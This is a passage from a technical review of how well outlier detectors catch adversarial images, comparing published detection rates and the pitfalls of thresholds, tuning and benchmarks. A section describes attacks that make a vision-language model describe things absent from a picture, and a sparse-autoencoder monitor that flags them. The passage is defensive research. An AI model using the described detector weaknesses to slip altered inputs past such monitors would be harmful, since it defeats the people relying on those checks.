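Premise 2 is that an attack moves an image far, in the representation the detector reads, compared with the ordinary variation among clean images. This premise often fails on raw pixels. In the earlier example, changing every value by 8/255 increased a photograph's distance to its nearest neighbour by only 1.5%. The same change can be much larger inside the classifier, because the attacker chose it for its effect on the classifier's output.

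### How a faint change grows

Take one unit in a hidden layer that adds up all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Suppose clean photographs vary along this pattern of weights with a standard deviation of 0.5. The weights form a vector of length $0.01\sqrt{3072}\approx0.55$, so the unit's value has a standard deviation of about 0.28 on clean photographs. An attack that moves every value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight changes the unit by

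$$3072\times0.01\times\frac{8}{255}\approx0.96,$$

or 3.5 standard deviations. Random changes of the same size typically move it by only 0.06 standard deviations.

Pixel distance combines this one direction with 3,071 others, along which photographs differ for reasons such as lighting and background. The unit does not respond to those differences, so the attack stands out more in the unit's value than in pixel distance.

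A successful attack must noticeably change the classifier's output, however little it changes the pixels. If a photograph has raw scores of 12 for "horse" and 4 for "truck", an attack that makes "truck" the higher score must change the gap between them by more than 8. But a detector receives only the attacked image, not the original, and the attacked image's activations may lie among those of ordinary trucks. An attack can therefore change an image's activations a lot without making it an outlier.

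### Where the attacked image lands

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, describe three places where an attacked image can land. A horse image altered to be classified as a truck may cross the classifier's boundary but stay far from the truck images, which makes it easy to detect. It may also land close to the truck images, either near the boundary or well past it, where a measure of distance or density may miss it. They followed a few MNIST digits through the steps of a BIM attack and measured the density of training images around each one in the last hidden layer. The density of the correct class fell and that of the wrong class rose, usually crossing near the step at which the label changed.

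In early layers, the activations of the attacked horse image are probably still close to those of clean horse images. A detector that compares them with the activations of all clean images finds nothing unusual there, which fits the layer-wise autoencoder result that many attacked images become separable from clean ones only near the end of the network. A detector that compares them with clean images labelled "truck", the label the classifier assigned, has more evidence of an attack because the activations are those of a horse.

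Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, built a detector on this mismatch. In each layer, it finds the $k$ nearest clean images and counts how many belong to each class. If $k_i$ neighbours belong to class $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the usual share of class $i$ among the neighbours of clean images with the same predicted label, the score is

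$$T=\sum_i k_i\ln\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}.$$

Suppose clean images labelled "truck" usually have 90% trucks and 5% horses among their neighbours. With ten neighbours, an image with nine trucks and one horse scores 0.7, and one with two trucks and eight horses scores 19.2. The score doesn't depend on the distances to the neighbours, so the second image can score this high even in the middle of a dense cluster of horse images.

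The detector then converts the scores into p-values, combines them across layers, and repeats the comparison for every class that might be the image's true class. An image gets a high final score if it is unusual for its predicted class but typical of another class. A clean image of a horse that the classifier mislabels as a truck should get an intermediate score, because the clean data for "truck" already includes such mistakes.

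On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, this detector beat five others, including two trained on adversarial images, in almost all of Raghuram and colleagues' tests. The detectors differed in both their scores and their use of the labels, so the comparison does not show how much the predicted class contributed.

### Density, dimensionality and distance in hidden layers

Three detectors from 2017 and 2018 applied classical outlier scores to activations instead of pixels. Each also trains a final classifier on adversarial images, so none is purely an outlier detector as published.

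**Kernel density** is the score that Feinman and colleagues used. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations in the last hidden layer and $X_t$ the training images of the predicted class $t$. Then

$$\hat K(x,X_t)=\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

and a low value marks an outlier. This is essentially the one-class SVM's score with equal weights, applied to the activations of one class at a time. The bandwidth $\sigma$ has the same role as the SVM's kernel width.

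To catch images that land close to the wrong class, they added a second measurement. They ran each image through the classifier 50 times with random units switched off and measured how much the output varied. A logistic regression combined the two measurements and reached an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, with noisy images counted as normal. Computing the density requires only clean images, but fitting the logistic regression requires adversarial ones, which may be why Raghuram and colleagues list the method as supervised in one place and unsupervised in another.

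Training on adversarial images can change what the score can detect. An attack that continues well past the boundary may reach a region where the wrong class is unusually dense. A logistic regression can learn to treat very high density as a sign of attack, while an outlier detector would score the image as especially normal. This might help explain the results Liu and colleagues report for the combined detector, which caught 99.9% of PGD images at 16/255 with no false positives, but only 30% to 37% of Carlini-Wagner images, with false-positive rates of 4% to 6%.

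**Local intrinsic dimensionality** (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In a flat plane, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, and in $m$ dimensions it multiplies the volume by $2^m$. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated $m$ around an image from the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

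$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

The LID estimate is high when all the neighbours are at nearly the same distance, as expected for a point that lies off the surface formed by the clean data. For example, an image with neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a LID of 1.7. If the image moves 3 units at right angles to the directions of all four neighbours, the distances become 3.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 5. The distance to the fourth neighbour grows by only a quarter, but the LID more than doubles, to 4.2.

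This advantage depends on the representation. If an image has three neighbours at pixel distances of 8, 9 and 10, moving it 1.74 at right angles to the directions of all three raises its LID only from 9.1 to 9.5. Ma and colleagues therefore computed LID in every layer, using the 20 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 images, and found that the gap between clean and adversarial images widened in deeper layers. They also constructed a normal and an adversarial point with the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but the normal point had an LID of 1.53 and the adversarial point 4.36.

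A classifier trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images used these values to decide whether an image was adversarial. Ma and colleagues reported that it generally did better than earlier detectors on five attacks, but in later tests by Raghuram and colleagues, LID did poorly in nearly every scenario. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found it ineffective against adversarial images made on a different network. The attacker fits these perturbations to the other network's gradients, so they may leave a weaker or different trace in the defended network's layers.

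**Class-wise Mahalanobis distance** comes from Lee and colleagues' work of 2018. It replaces the single elliptical cloud of the pixel version with one cloud per class:

$$D_c^2(x)=(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ describes the variation within classes. Suppose two equally common classes have averages of −5 and +5 on some coordinate, each with a standard deviation of 1. An image at 0 sits exactly at the overall average, so a single cloud gives it the lowest possible score. With separate clouds, it is five standard deviations from both classes. A logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial images combines the distances from several layers.

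A detector can measure an image's distance to the nearest class or to the class the network predicts. If an attacked image of a horse still resembles horses in an early layer, it passes a check based on the nearest class, but it can fail one based on the predicted class because the network no longer predicts "horse".

### Outputs and other short summaries

A detector can also read the classifier's class probabilities. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, fitted an Isolation Forest to the probabilities for clean validation images and tested it on images from other data sets. Its average AUROC was 0.92 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which returns ten probabilities, but 0.71 for a CIFAR-100 classifier, which returns a hundred. Using only the classifier's highest probability gave 0.89 for CIFAR-10 and 0.86 for CIFAR-100.

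These were new objects, and a classifier tends to spread its probabilities across several classes for such objects. But an attacker directly controls the output and can aim for a confident mistake. If the classifier returns 99% for "truck", a detector that reads only the probabilities cannot distinguish an attacked image of a horse from a clear photograph of a truck.

In *Nowhere to Hide*, Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by combining an autoencoder's reconstruction error with a second number, which compares the classifier's outputs for the image and its reconstruction, as MagNet does. On CIFAR-10, the second number is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. On ImageNet, it is 1 if the predicted label changes and 0 otherwise. They fitted the Isolation Forest on 400 pairs of these numbers, all from clean images.

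Reconstruction error and the change in the classifier's output between an image and its autoencoder copy detect different attacks. The PGD images with a budget of 0.1 differed from the originals by an average $L_2$ distance of 3.8. This is a squared change of 0.0047 per value, about nine times the autoencoder's average error on clean CIFAR-10 images. The PGD images' reconstruction errors stood out clearly, but the classifier's output hardly differed between image and copy, presumably because the copy kept enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier again. For one set of Carlini-Wagner images, the squared change was less than 2% of the average clean error. Their reconstruction errors looked normal, but copying removed enough of the perturbation to change the output for most of them.

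The detection rates cover budgets from 0.1 to 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD, and several confidence settings for Carlini-Wagner:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 100% |
| BIM | 100% | 64–66% |
| PGD | 100% | 98–100% |
| DeepFool | 83% | 61% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 79–85% | 60–84% |

The smallest of these budgets is about 26/255, which is large for CIFAR-10. In a separate comparison, the detector still flagged every FGSM, BIM and PGD image at 8/255, with a false-positive rate of 10%.

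The ImageNet rates are less useful than they look because the detector also flagged many clean images. Liu and colleagues tested on 50 clean images and reported precision, the share of flagged images that are adversarial. For the stronger FGSM attacks, precision was 78.13%, which corresponds to 50 correct detections and 14 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 28%. The precision figures for Carlini-Wagner imply about 23 false alarms, or 46%. A changed label may be a poor warning sign on ImageNet because, with 1,000 classes, slightly blurring a clean photograph can also change its label.

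### Sparse features in a vision-language model

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) applies a different kind of autoencoder to a vision-language model, which takes a picture and replies in text. The attacks make the model describe something the picture does not show. A sparse autoencoder has a long latent vector in which only a few entries, or features, are active at a time; here, 64 of 32,768 are active for each part of the image.

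The sparse autoencoder in SAEgis learns to reconstruct the model's activations. To choose which features to monitor, the researchers ran 800 clean and 100 adversarial images through the model and selected the 256 features whose activity rose most under attack. A new image's outlier score is the average number of these features active in each part of it. The detector doesn't use the reconstruction error, which barely differed between clean and adversarial images. The researchers set the threshold on 100 other images, all clean, aiming for a false-positive rate of 2%.

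One baseline is a "dense" detector, which uses the ordinary activations and checks whether an image is closer to the average clean or the average adversarial image. Another baseline, PIP, trains a support vector machine on the model's attention patterns. The table gives average F1 scores in percent, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. The cross-domain tests used images from a different data set than the one used to set up the detector. The cross-attack tests used a different attack, and the last column shows how much F1 changed as a result.

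| Detector | Same data and attack | New data | Change with a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one layer | 93.0 | 75.1 | −40.9 |
| Dense, three layers | 98.0 | 82.2 | +0.4 |
| PIP | 95.0 | 79.4 | −4.7 |
| SAEgis, one layer | 93.7 | 88.4 | −36.3 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.3 | 94.4 | +0.1 |

On familiar data, the sparse features work no better than dense activations from the same three layers. They help when the data change, mainly by preventing false alarms. In one test, the researchers set up both three-layer detectors on medical images and then ran them on everyday photographs. Judging by the published precision, the dense detector flagged about 95 of 100 clean photographs, and SAEgis, the sparse one, flagged about 10. The two detectors also calculate their scores differently, so the sparse features may not explain the whole difference.

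The cross-attack tests include a cleaner comparison, in which SAEgis stays the same and only the layer changes. The researchers selected the features with an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested them on a stronger one, M-Attack. The detection rates on the three data sets were:

| Layer | NIPS17 | LLaVA | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block of the vision encoder | 91% | 98% | 83% |
| Projection into the language model | 35% | 58% | 30% |
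| Three layers combined | 99% | 99% | 90% |

The false-positive rate was between 0% and 3% in every case. On NIPS17, moving the same detector from one layer to another raised its detection rate by 56 percentage points. The researchers suggest that different attacks leave similar fine textures, which appear in early layers, but shift the later layers in different ways. The earliest layer worked best here, whereas the layer-wise autoencoders detected many attacks only near the end of the network, so reading a deeper layer is not reliably better.

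### Changing the features under a fixed detector

*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) also kept its detectors fixed, but changed the features by training small auxiliary networks on top of the layers of an unchanged classifier. Each auxiliary network compresses one layer's activations into a low-dimensional unit vector, so every image becomes a point on a sphere.

Training uses only clean images and the ArcFace loss, which gives each class a centre on the sphere. The loss adds a fixed margin to the angle between an image and the centre of its own class, so an image has to lie well inside its class for the loss to be small. This produces tight, widely separated clusters, which Mizrahi and colleagues expect to make small adversarial shifts easier to see.

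They gave the new features to two existing detectors. Deep k-nearest neighbours (DKNN) compares an image's neighbours in several layers with those of stored clean images. Deep neural rejection (DNR) attaches support vector machines to several layers and rejects images for which the layers are inconsistent. The tests covered CIFAR-10, a collection of mammal photographs in 45 classes and six classes from ImageNet, with three classifiers for each. AutoAttack combines several attacks, including a version of PGD. At a budget of 8/255, the average F1 scores were:

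| Detector | Features | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKNN | Original | 72.8 | 86.4 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| DKNN | Auxiliary | 76.9 | 91.7 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
| DNR | Original | 68.9 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| DNR | Auxiliary | 79.7 | 95.1 | 88.3 | 85.8 |

Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 for each test, which a defender without labelled adversarial images cannot do. Individual results also differed widely from the averages. DNR scored 66.4 against PGD when it used the original features of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, about what it would get by flagging every image if half were adversarial. The auxiliary features raised this score to 98.9. For VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, they lowered DNR's score against Carlini-Wagner from 98.6 to 89.9.

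DKNN beats DNR on every attack by 0.8 to 8.1 points with the original features, but DNR beats DKNN on every attack by 1.7 to 3.4 points with the auxiliary features. Switching from the original to the auxiliary features adds 4.1 to 5.9 points for DKNN and 7.9 to 16.8 for DNR. A gap of five or ten points between two detectors that read different features could therefore come entirely from the features, and changing the features may even change which detector does better.

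## What makes a measured detection rate fair and reliable

Premise 4 is that a threshold set on clean images holds for new data and new attacks. Every published detection rate relies on this premise, because the rate is measured on one batch of images and a defender will run the detector on others. A rate is reliable if it would stay the same, apart from sampling error, on new clean and adversarial images. A comparison is fair if the detectors differ only in their method, so they must use the same features, score the same images and get the same amount of tuning.

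A fair comparison can still produce unreliable rates. If a researcher tunes two detectors to the same extent on the test images, both rates will be too high, though the better detector may still have the higher rate.

### One detector, many detection rates

Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 for clean and adversarial images alike, but average 1.5 higher for the adversarial ones. Its AUROC is about 0.86. It detects 59% of adversarial images at a false-positive rate of 10%, 44% at 5%, and 20% at 1%.

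In PyOD, the contamination setting determines which of these rates a user gets. PyOD flags the chosen share of the fitting data, so with clean data a setting of 0.1 gives a false-positive rate of about 10%, and 0.01 gives about 1%. A weaker detector, with a shift of 1.2 and an AUROC of 0.80, catches 47% of attacks at a setting of 0.1, more than twice as many as the better detector catches at 0.01. Two studies that use different settings can therefore rank the same detectors in opposite orders. If the fitting data contain outliers, the same setting gives a lower false-positive rate, because the outliers take up part of the share that PyOD flags.

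Marques and colleagues compared 14 detectors using both AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the final yes-or-no decisions match the truth. The MCC is 1 if all the decisions are right, −1 if they are all wrong and about 0 for guessing. Suppose five clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and five outliers all score higher. The AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.15 the detector flags four of the clean images along with the outliers, and the MCC is only 0.33.

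Support vector data description (SVDD), which draws a sphere around the clean data, had a similar problem. It ranked the data well, but its boundary was in the wrong place. When one class counted as normal, SVDD had an average AUROC of 0.85 and LOF had 0.84, but their MCCs were 0.32 and 0.49. Of all 14 detectors, SVDD had the best average rank by AUROC and was one of the two worst by MCC.

A threshold also depends on which clean images the researcher used to set it. Suppose the researcher used 100, as in the sparse-autoencoder study, and the detector flags any image that scores at least as high as the second-highest of them. The false-positive rate on new images from the same source will average 2%, but its 95% range is 0.2% to 5.4%. With 1,000 images and the twentieth-highest score as the threshold, the range narrows to about 1.2% to 2.9%.

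Setting a threshold with more images doesn't keep its false-positive rate on target if the new clean images come from a different source. If a new camera raises every clean score by half a standard deviation, a threshold meant for a 5% false-positive rate produces a 13% rate, and one meant for 1% produces 3.4%. In real tests, MagNet's rate was far below its 5% target when it was retested, while USAD's two statistics exceeded their targets on clean batches from CIFAR-10.1.

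### How rare the attacks are

Precision, the share of flagged images that are adversarial, depends on how common adversarial images are in the test set, but the detection rate and the false-positive rate do not. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% has a precision of 95% on a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a set of 100,000 images contains 100 adversarial images and 99,900 clean ones. The detector flags 95 of the adversarial images and 4,995 of the clean ones, so its precision is 95/5,090, or about 2%. Raising precision to 50% at the same detection rate would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

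The F-scores combine precision and detection rate, so they also change with the share of inputs that are attacks. *DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) provides a measured example, although its data are readings from simulated aircraft engines, not images. A neural network uses the readings to predict how long an engine will last, and FGSM alters some readings to make the prediction wrong. The researchers fitted LOF and a one-class SVM on clean data, using 37 features that included averages, measures of irregularity and the hidden values of an autoencoder.

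They reported $F_2$, which gives more weight to missed attacks than to false alarms:

$$F_2=\frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP+4\,FN+FP},$$

where $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false alarms. On one of the four data sets, LOF's $F_2$ was 78% when 1% of the test data were adversarial and 98% when 20% were. Gungor and colleagues concluded that detectors have difficulty recognising adversarial samples when these are very scarce.

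The whole rise in $F_2$ could come from the formula. If LOF always catches 99% of attacks and flags 1.4% of clean readings, then among 10,000 readings with 1% adversarial, it catches 99 attacks, misses one and raises about 139 false alarms, for an $F_2$ of 78%. With 20% adversarial, it catches 1,980, misses 20 and raises 112 false alarms, for an $F_2$ of 98%. Detection may also have become easier, since the features cover a sliding window of readings and a higher adversarial share puts more altered readings in each window, but $F_2$ alone cannot separate the two effects.

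The scores have another problem. Gungor and colleagues tried six contamination settings for LOF, from 0.001 to 0.2, and reported the best result. The table shows how much this can matter for the detector with a shift of 1.5, assuming that the contamination setting equals the false-positive rate:

| Contamination setting | Detection rate | $F_2$, 1% adversarial | $F_2$, 20% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
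| 0.001 | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.005 | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| 0.05 | 44% | 24% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 20% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 15% | 67% |

The best setting is 0.05 when attacks are rare and 0.2 when they are common. Finding the best setting requires labelled attacks, which a user in a real factory would not have.

LOF averaged an $F_2$ of 89%, against 63% for the one-class SVM. The gap is more believable than either figure, because each detector was tried at six settings (for the SVM, six values of its parameter $\nu$). But the search did not cover the SVM's kernel width, which can determine whether the method works at all.

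### Tuning with the answers in hand

A researcher who tries many settings and reports the best will overstate the detection rate even if the settings make no difference. Suppose 20 settings all have a true detection rate of 50%, and the researcher tests each one on a different set of 100 adversarial images. The best result will be about 59% on average. Using the same 100 images for every setting makes the results more alike, which reduces the overstatement but doesn't remove it.

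Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, found signs of this in research on unusual events in video. Most earlier studies had saved a network after each pass through the training data and reported whichever version did best on the test set. Yao and colleagues always used the last version. Under this rule, AR-Net, one of the oldest methods, came first in every combination of features and video segments they tried. Its average area under the precision-recall curve (AUCPR, where higher is better) was 0.437, compared with 0.309 for MGFN, a newer and more complex method. They attribute the reversal partly to the stricter rule, which hurts networks whose results fluctuate during training.

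Unequal tuning can also determine which detector scores best. Marques and colleagues describe an earlier study that chose the best parameters for some of its detectors by cross-validation but tried only three arbitrary values for LOF. Their own comparison has a milder version of this problem, because angle-based outlier detection has no parameter to tune apart from the threshold and so could not benefit from the search that helped the other detectors.

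Defenders need a way to choose settings without labelled attacks. Marques and colleagues tested three methods that create artificial outliers and choose the settings that reject them best while keeping most of the normal data:

- Uniform object generation scatters random points through a sphere around the data. Even 100,000 points are enough only up to about 15 or 20 dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.
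- Data perturbation adds random noise to the normal points.
- Self-adaptive data shifting finds points at the edge of the data and pushes them outwards. In high dimensions, nearly every point looks like an edge.

The detectors that ranked highest by AUROC after tuning on labelled outliers stayed near the top with self-adaptive data shifting, but SVDD became one of the worst with the other two methods. Data perturbation is a questionable guide for adversarial images in particular, because it favours detectors that flag random noise, and a good detector of attacks should ignore harmless noise.

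Another option is to average each detector's results over a range of sensible settings, as Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2024) did in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data*. This removes the advantage of picking the best setting, but the result then depends on the range. For the one-class SVM, Bouman and colleagues used values of $\nu$ from 0.5 to 0.9, while Gungor and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.2. Since $\nu$ is the minimum share of fitting points that become support vectors, these ranges produce quite different detectors. Bouman and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which the one-class SVM came last of six detectors unless it had much more labelled data for tuning than the others. A low rank for the one-class SVM may therefore reflect its tuning more than the method itself.

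### Which images count

An attack can fail, leaving an altered image that the classifier still labels correctly. Suppose 60 of 100 altered images fool the classifier, and the detector catches 30 of those 60 and 38 of the other 40. Counting every altered image gives a detection rate of 68%, but the detector catches only half of the images that fool the classifier. This mistake is likely when the budget is large and the classifier is hard to fool, as in Rojas's MNIST test, where almost none of the altered digits fooled it.

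Reusing fitting images in the test can make a detector look worse or better than it is. For example, suppose a detector scores an image by the distance to its nearest neighbour in the fitting data, and new clean photographs lie about 10 units from theirs. If the researcher attacks photographs from the fitting data with a budget of 8/255, each adversarial image is at most 1.74 units from its original. It therefore looks far more normal than a new clean photograph, and the AUROC is close to 0. If the clean test images also come from the fitting data, each has a distance of 0, and the AUROC rises to 1. Neither result measures how well the detector catches attacks on new photographs.

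A detector trained on labelled attacks may recognise a photograph if the clean version is in the training set and the adversarial version is in the test set. Researchers should therefore split the original photographs into training and test sets before attacking them, so that every version of a photograph stays in the same set. Near-duplicates should stay together for the same reason.

The clean and adversarial images must also go through the same processing. An ordinary image file stores each brightness level as one of 256 values, while an attack such as Carlini-Wagner produces values in between. If the researcher never rounds the adversarial images, a detector can identify them by these fractional values. That clue disappears once an attacker saves the image as an ordinary file. Compressing or resizing only one group creates similar clues.

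### Scaling and features

Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, warn that common preparation steps can hide outliers. PCA may discard the low-variance directions that separate outliers from normal data, and ordinary scaling can compress the extreme values that many detectors rely on. They suggest scaling by the median and the median absolute deviation instead. This method works badly for the border pixels of MNIST, which are almost always zero, because their median absolute deviation is zero and the formula divides by it. How a researcher handles those pixels can decide the result, since any change to the border is easy to detect.

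Features can reverse a ranking outright. In 2025, Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *FlexUOD*, ran a one-class SVM and an Isolation Forest on features from two pretrained networks, ResNet-50 and CLIP. One class of photographs was normal and pictures of other classes were the outliers. The AUROCs, averaged over outlier shares from 1% to 50%, include STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes:

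| Features | Detector | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | One-class SVM | 0.902 | 0.802 | 0.858 |
| ResNet-50 | Isolation Forest | 0.818 | 0.760 | 0.784 |
| CLIP | One-class SVM | 0.896 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| CLIP | Isolation Forest | 0.930 | 0.878 | 0.854 |

The one-class SVM wins on all three collections with ResNet-50 features but loses on all three with CLIP features. The same reversal occurs on the two other photograph collections in the study. Yao and colleagues also found that pretrained features change the ranking of methods, so they gave every detector the same features for each type of data.

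### Outliers in the fitting data

A defender normally fits a detector on clean images. Some experiments instead fit it on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, and their detection rates depend on how much of the mixture is adversarial.

In a Mahalanobis detector, attacked images in the fitting data inflate the estimated variances, as other outliers do. A shift of 0.05 adds 25 to the squared score when the detector is fitted on clean images. If 10% of the fitting images carry the same attack, half of them shifted up and half down, the estimated variance rises from 0.0001 to 0.00035, and the same shift adds only about 7.

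Proximity-based detectors suffer from masking, in which similar outliers form a cluster and make one another look normal. If the fitting data include several attacked copies of one photograph at 8/255, the copies will all be within 3.5 units of one another, while ordinary photographs are 10 units from their neighbours. The copies will therefore seem to lie in a crowded region.

Contamination also makes the threshold hard to set, because a user has to guess the share of outliers. Some methods estimate it from the scores. Liu and colleagues show two examples, chosen to illustrate hard cases, in which a pair of existing estimators did badly:

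| True share of outliers | KARCH | REGR | FlexUOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.2% | 29.4% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 15.9% | 12.4% | 29.1% |

If a detector flags 29.4% of the data when only 5% are outliers, it must flag at least a quarter of the normal images, however good its scores are. If it flags 12.4% when 30% are outliers, it can catch at most 41% of the outliers. FlexUOD instead estimates the share of outliers from how closely two rankings of the data agree. One ranking comes from a scoring rule that works at any share of outliers, and the other from a rule that works only when there are many.

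These tests used pictures of the wrong class, and the two rankings might not agree in the same way for small adversarial changes. More generally, a detection rate measured with 10% contamination does not predict performance after fitting on clean images, or vice versa.

### A new attack and the OD-test

Premise 4 also covers attacks that the researcher did not use when setting up the detector. Suppose the researcher picks a threshold that catches 95% of images from an attack that raises the score by 3 standard deviations. The false-positive rate is about 9%, and the same threshold catches only 36% of images from an attack that raises the score by 1 standard deviation. Setting the threshold on clean images avoids fitting it to one attack, but it doesn't make the weaker attack easier to catch.

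The OD-test, which Shafaei, Schmidt and Little proposed in 2018 for out-of-distribution images, uses three data sets instead of two. One provides the normal images, another provides outliers for choosing the threshold and other settings, and the third provides outliers of a different kind for the final test. With only two data sets, the outliers used for tuning and testing come from the same source, so the result measures how well the detector handles a kind of outlier it was tuned on.

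The same idea works for attacks. A researcher could tune on FGSM images, test on Carlini-Wagner images, and then repeat this with other pairs. Tuning on BIM and testing on PGD would be a weak test, because the two attacks are nearly the same.

Yao and colleagues tested detectors that learn from a few labelled anomalies. They split the anomalies by their distance from the centre of the normal data, trained on the distant kinds and added nearer kinds to the test. Three specialised detectors scored highest when the test contained no new kinds, but fell below general-purpose classifiers such as gradient-boosted decision trees as the share of new kinds rose. Some detectors that reconstruct normal data were steadier, but usually did no better than ordinary unsupervised detectors. A detector trained on large FGSM changes may fail in the same way on DeepFool images, which lie closer to the clean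 data. The sparse-autoencoder study found a similar failure on images, where its one-layer detectors lost more than 36 points of F1 on a new attack.

### What the general benchmarks found

Large benchmarks of ordinary outlier detection help check how stable detector rankings are. ADBench, by Han and colleagues (2022), is the usual starting point. According to Bouman and colleagues, it compared 14 unsupervised detectors, at their suggested settings, on 47 tabular data sets and found no significant differences among them. Differences appeared when Han and colleagues separated the outliers by type. Röchner and colleagues report that LOF ranked low overall but beat the others on local outliers, which lie in a sparse spot next to a dense cluster. The k-nearest-neighbour detector was best on global outliers, which lie far from all the data, and the two neural methods, Deep SVDD and DAGMM, came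 last.

Bouman and colleagues tested 33 detectors on 52 tabular data sets. The overall winner was Extended Isolation Forest, a version of Isolation Forest whose cuts can combine several features. They then grouped the data sets by which detectors did well on them, and called one group local and the other global. The average AUROCs were:

| Detector | All data sets | Local group | Global group |
|---|---|---|---|
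| Extended Isolation Forest | 0.770 | 0.646 | 0.849 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.755 |
| One-class SVM | 0.723 | 0.573 | 0.813 |
| Autoencoder | 0.719 | 0.565 | 0.812 |
| ECOD | 0.713 | 0.538 | 0.815 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.617 | 0.695 | 0.580 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.596 | 0.554 | 0.621 |

LOF performs much worse than the autoencoder on the global group and much better on the local group. This reversal is so large partly because the detectors' own results defined the groups. But two data sets that earlier researchers had constructed to contain local and global outliers fell into the expected groups. The results also conflict with ADBench, where nearest neighbours performed best on global outliers, so it is still unsettled which detector to recommend for each type of outlier.

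Bouman and colleagues left out of their averages the data sets on which nearly every detector was close to guessing, and swapped the normal and outlier labels on some where the detectors did worse than guessing. This may be reasonable when searching for discernible outliers, but a defender can't do either if an attack produces images that look more normal than clean ones.

Röchner and colleagues question whether the averages measure progress. They built a deliberately simple detector called Quantiles, which scores an input by the share of its features that fall below the 5th percentile or above the 95th percentile of the normal data. It ranked second of five on ADBench, slightly ahead of Deep SVDD, GoAD (another neural method) and a one-class SVM, though none of these three differences was statistically significant. Yet Quantiles cannot detect a point in the middle of a ring of normal data,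 because neither coordinate of that point is extreme.

Quantiles would also do poorly on a small attack. Suppose each pixel value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the attack moves every value up or down by 8/255, regardless of its original value. On average, the share of extreme values in an image rises from 10% to about 10.3%, which is much less than the difference between a dim photograph and a bright one. A detector can therefore do well on the general benchmark and still be nearly useless against adversarial images.

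In Marques and colleagues' tests, Isolation Forest tied for the best average AUROC, 0.89, on the larger data sets, but it scored 0.80 on data sets with more than 200 features, where the best detector scored 0.94. Raw images have thousands of features, and each tree in the forest tests only a few of them.

WSADBench, a benchmark by Yao and colleagues, covers 36 methods and 61 data sets, including images, text and video. No method was best everywhere, but the results show that even a few labels can improve detection. On tabular data, the median unsupervised detector had an AUCPR of 0.365, while DevNet reached 0.555 with labels for only 1% of the anomalies. On images, the median was 0.360, and the best method with the same share of labels reached 0.520. If one detector learned from labelled attacks and another did not, the gap between them may reflect the labels more than the method.

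The rankings in these benchmarks carry over poorly to adversarial images. Their outliers are unusual records, defective objects or pictures of another class, none of them designed to fool a classifier. Bouman and colleagues leave raw images to future work, and for image data, ADBench and WSADBench give the detectors features from a neural network. Röchner and colleagues argue that deliberately hidden outliers need their own benchmark that prioritizes high precision, though their examples are fraud and network intrusion.

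The findings about method carry over better to adversarial images because they concern how the experiment is run, not the kind of outlier. If features, settings and the choice of data sets can change how detectors rank on ordinary outliers, there is no reason to expect the ranking to be more stable on adversarial images, which often differ less from normal inputs.

### A checklist for a fair test

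- Divide the original photographs before attacking any of them, and keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split.
- Put clean and adversarial images through the same rounding, compression and resizing.
- Fit all the detectors on the same clean images, with the same features. To study the features, change them for every detector at once.
- State the attack's budget and success rate, and count only images that fool the classifier in the detection rate.
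- Allow each detector a similar number of settings, and choose among them without using the attacks in the final test.
- Set the threshold on one group of clean images and measure the false-positive rate on another.
- Report detection rates at the same low false-positive rates, such as 1% and 5%, alongside the AUROC.
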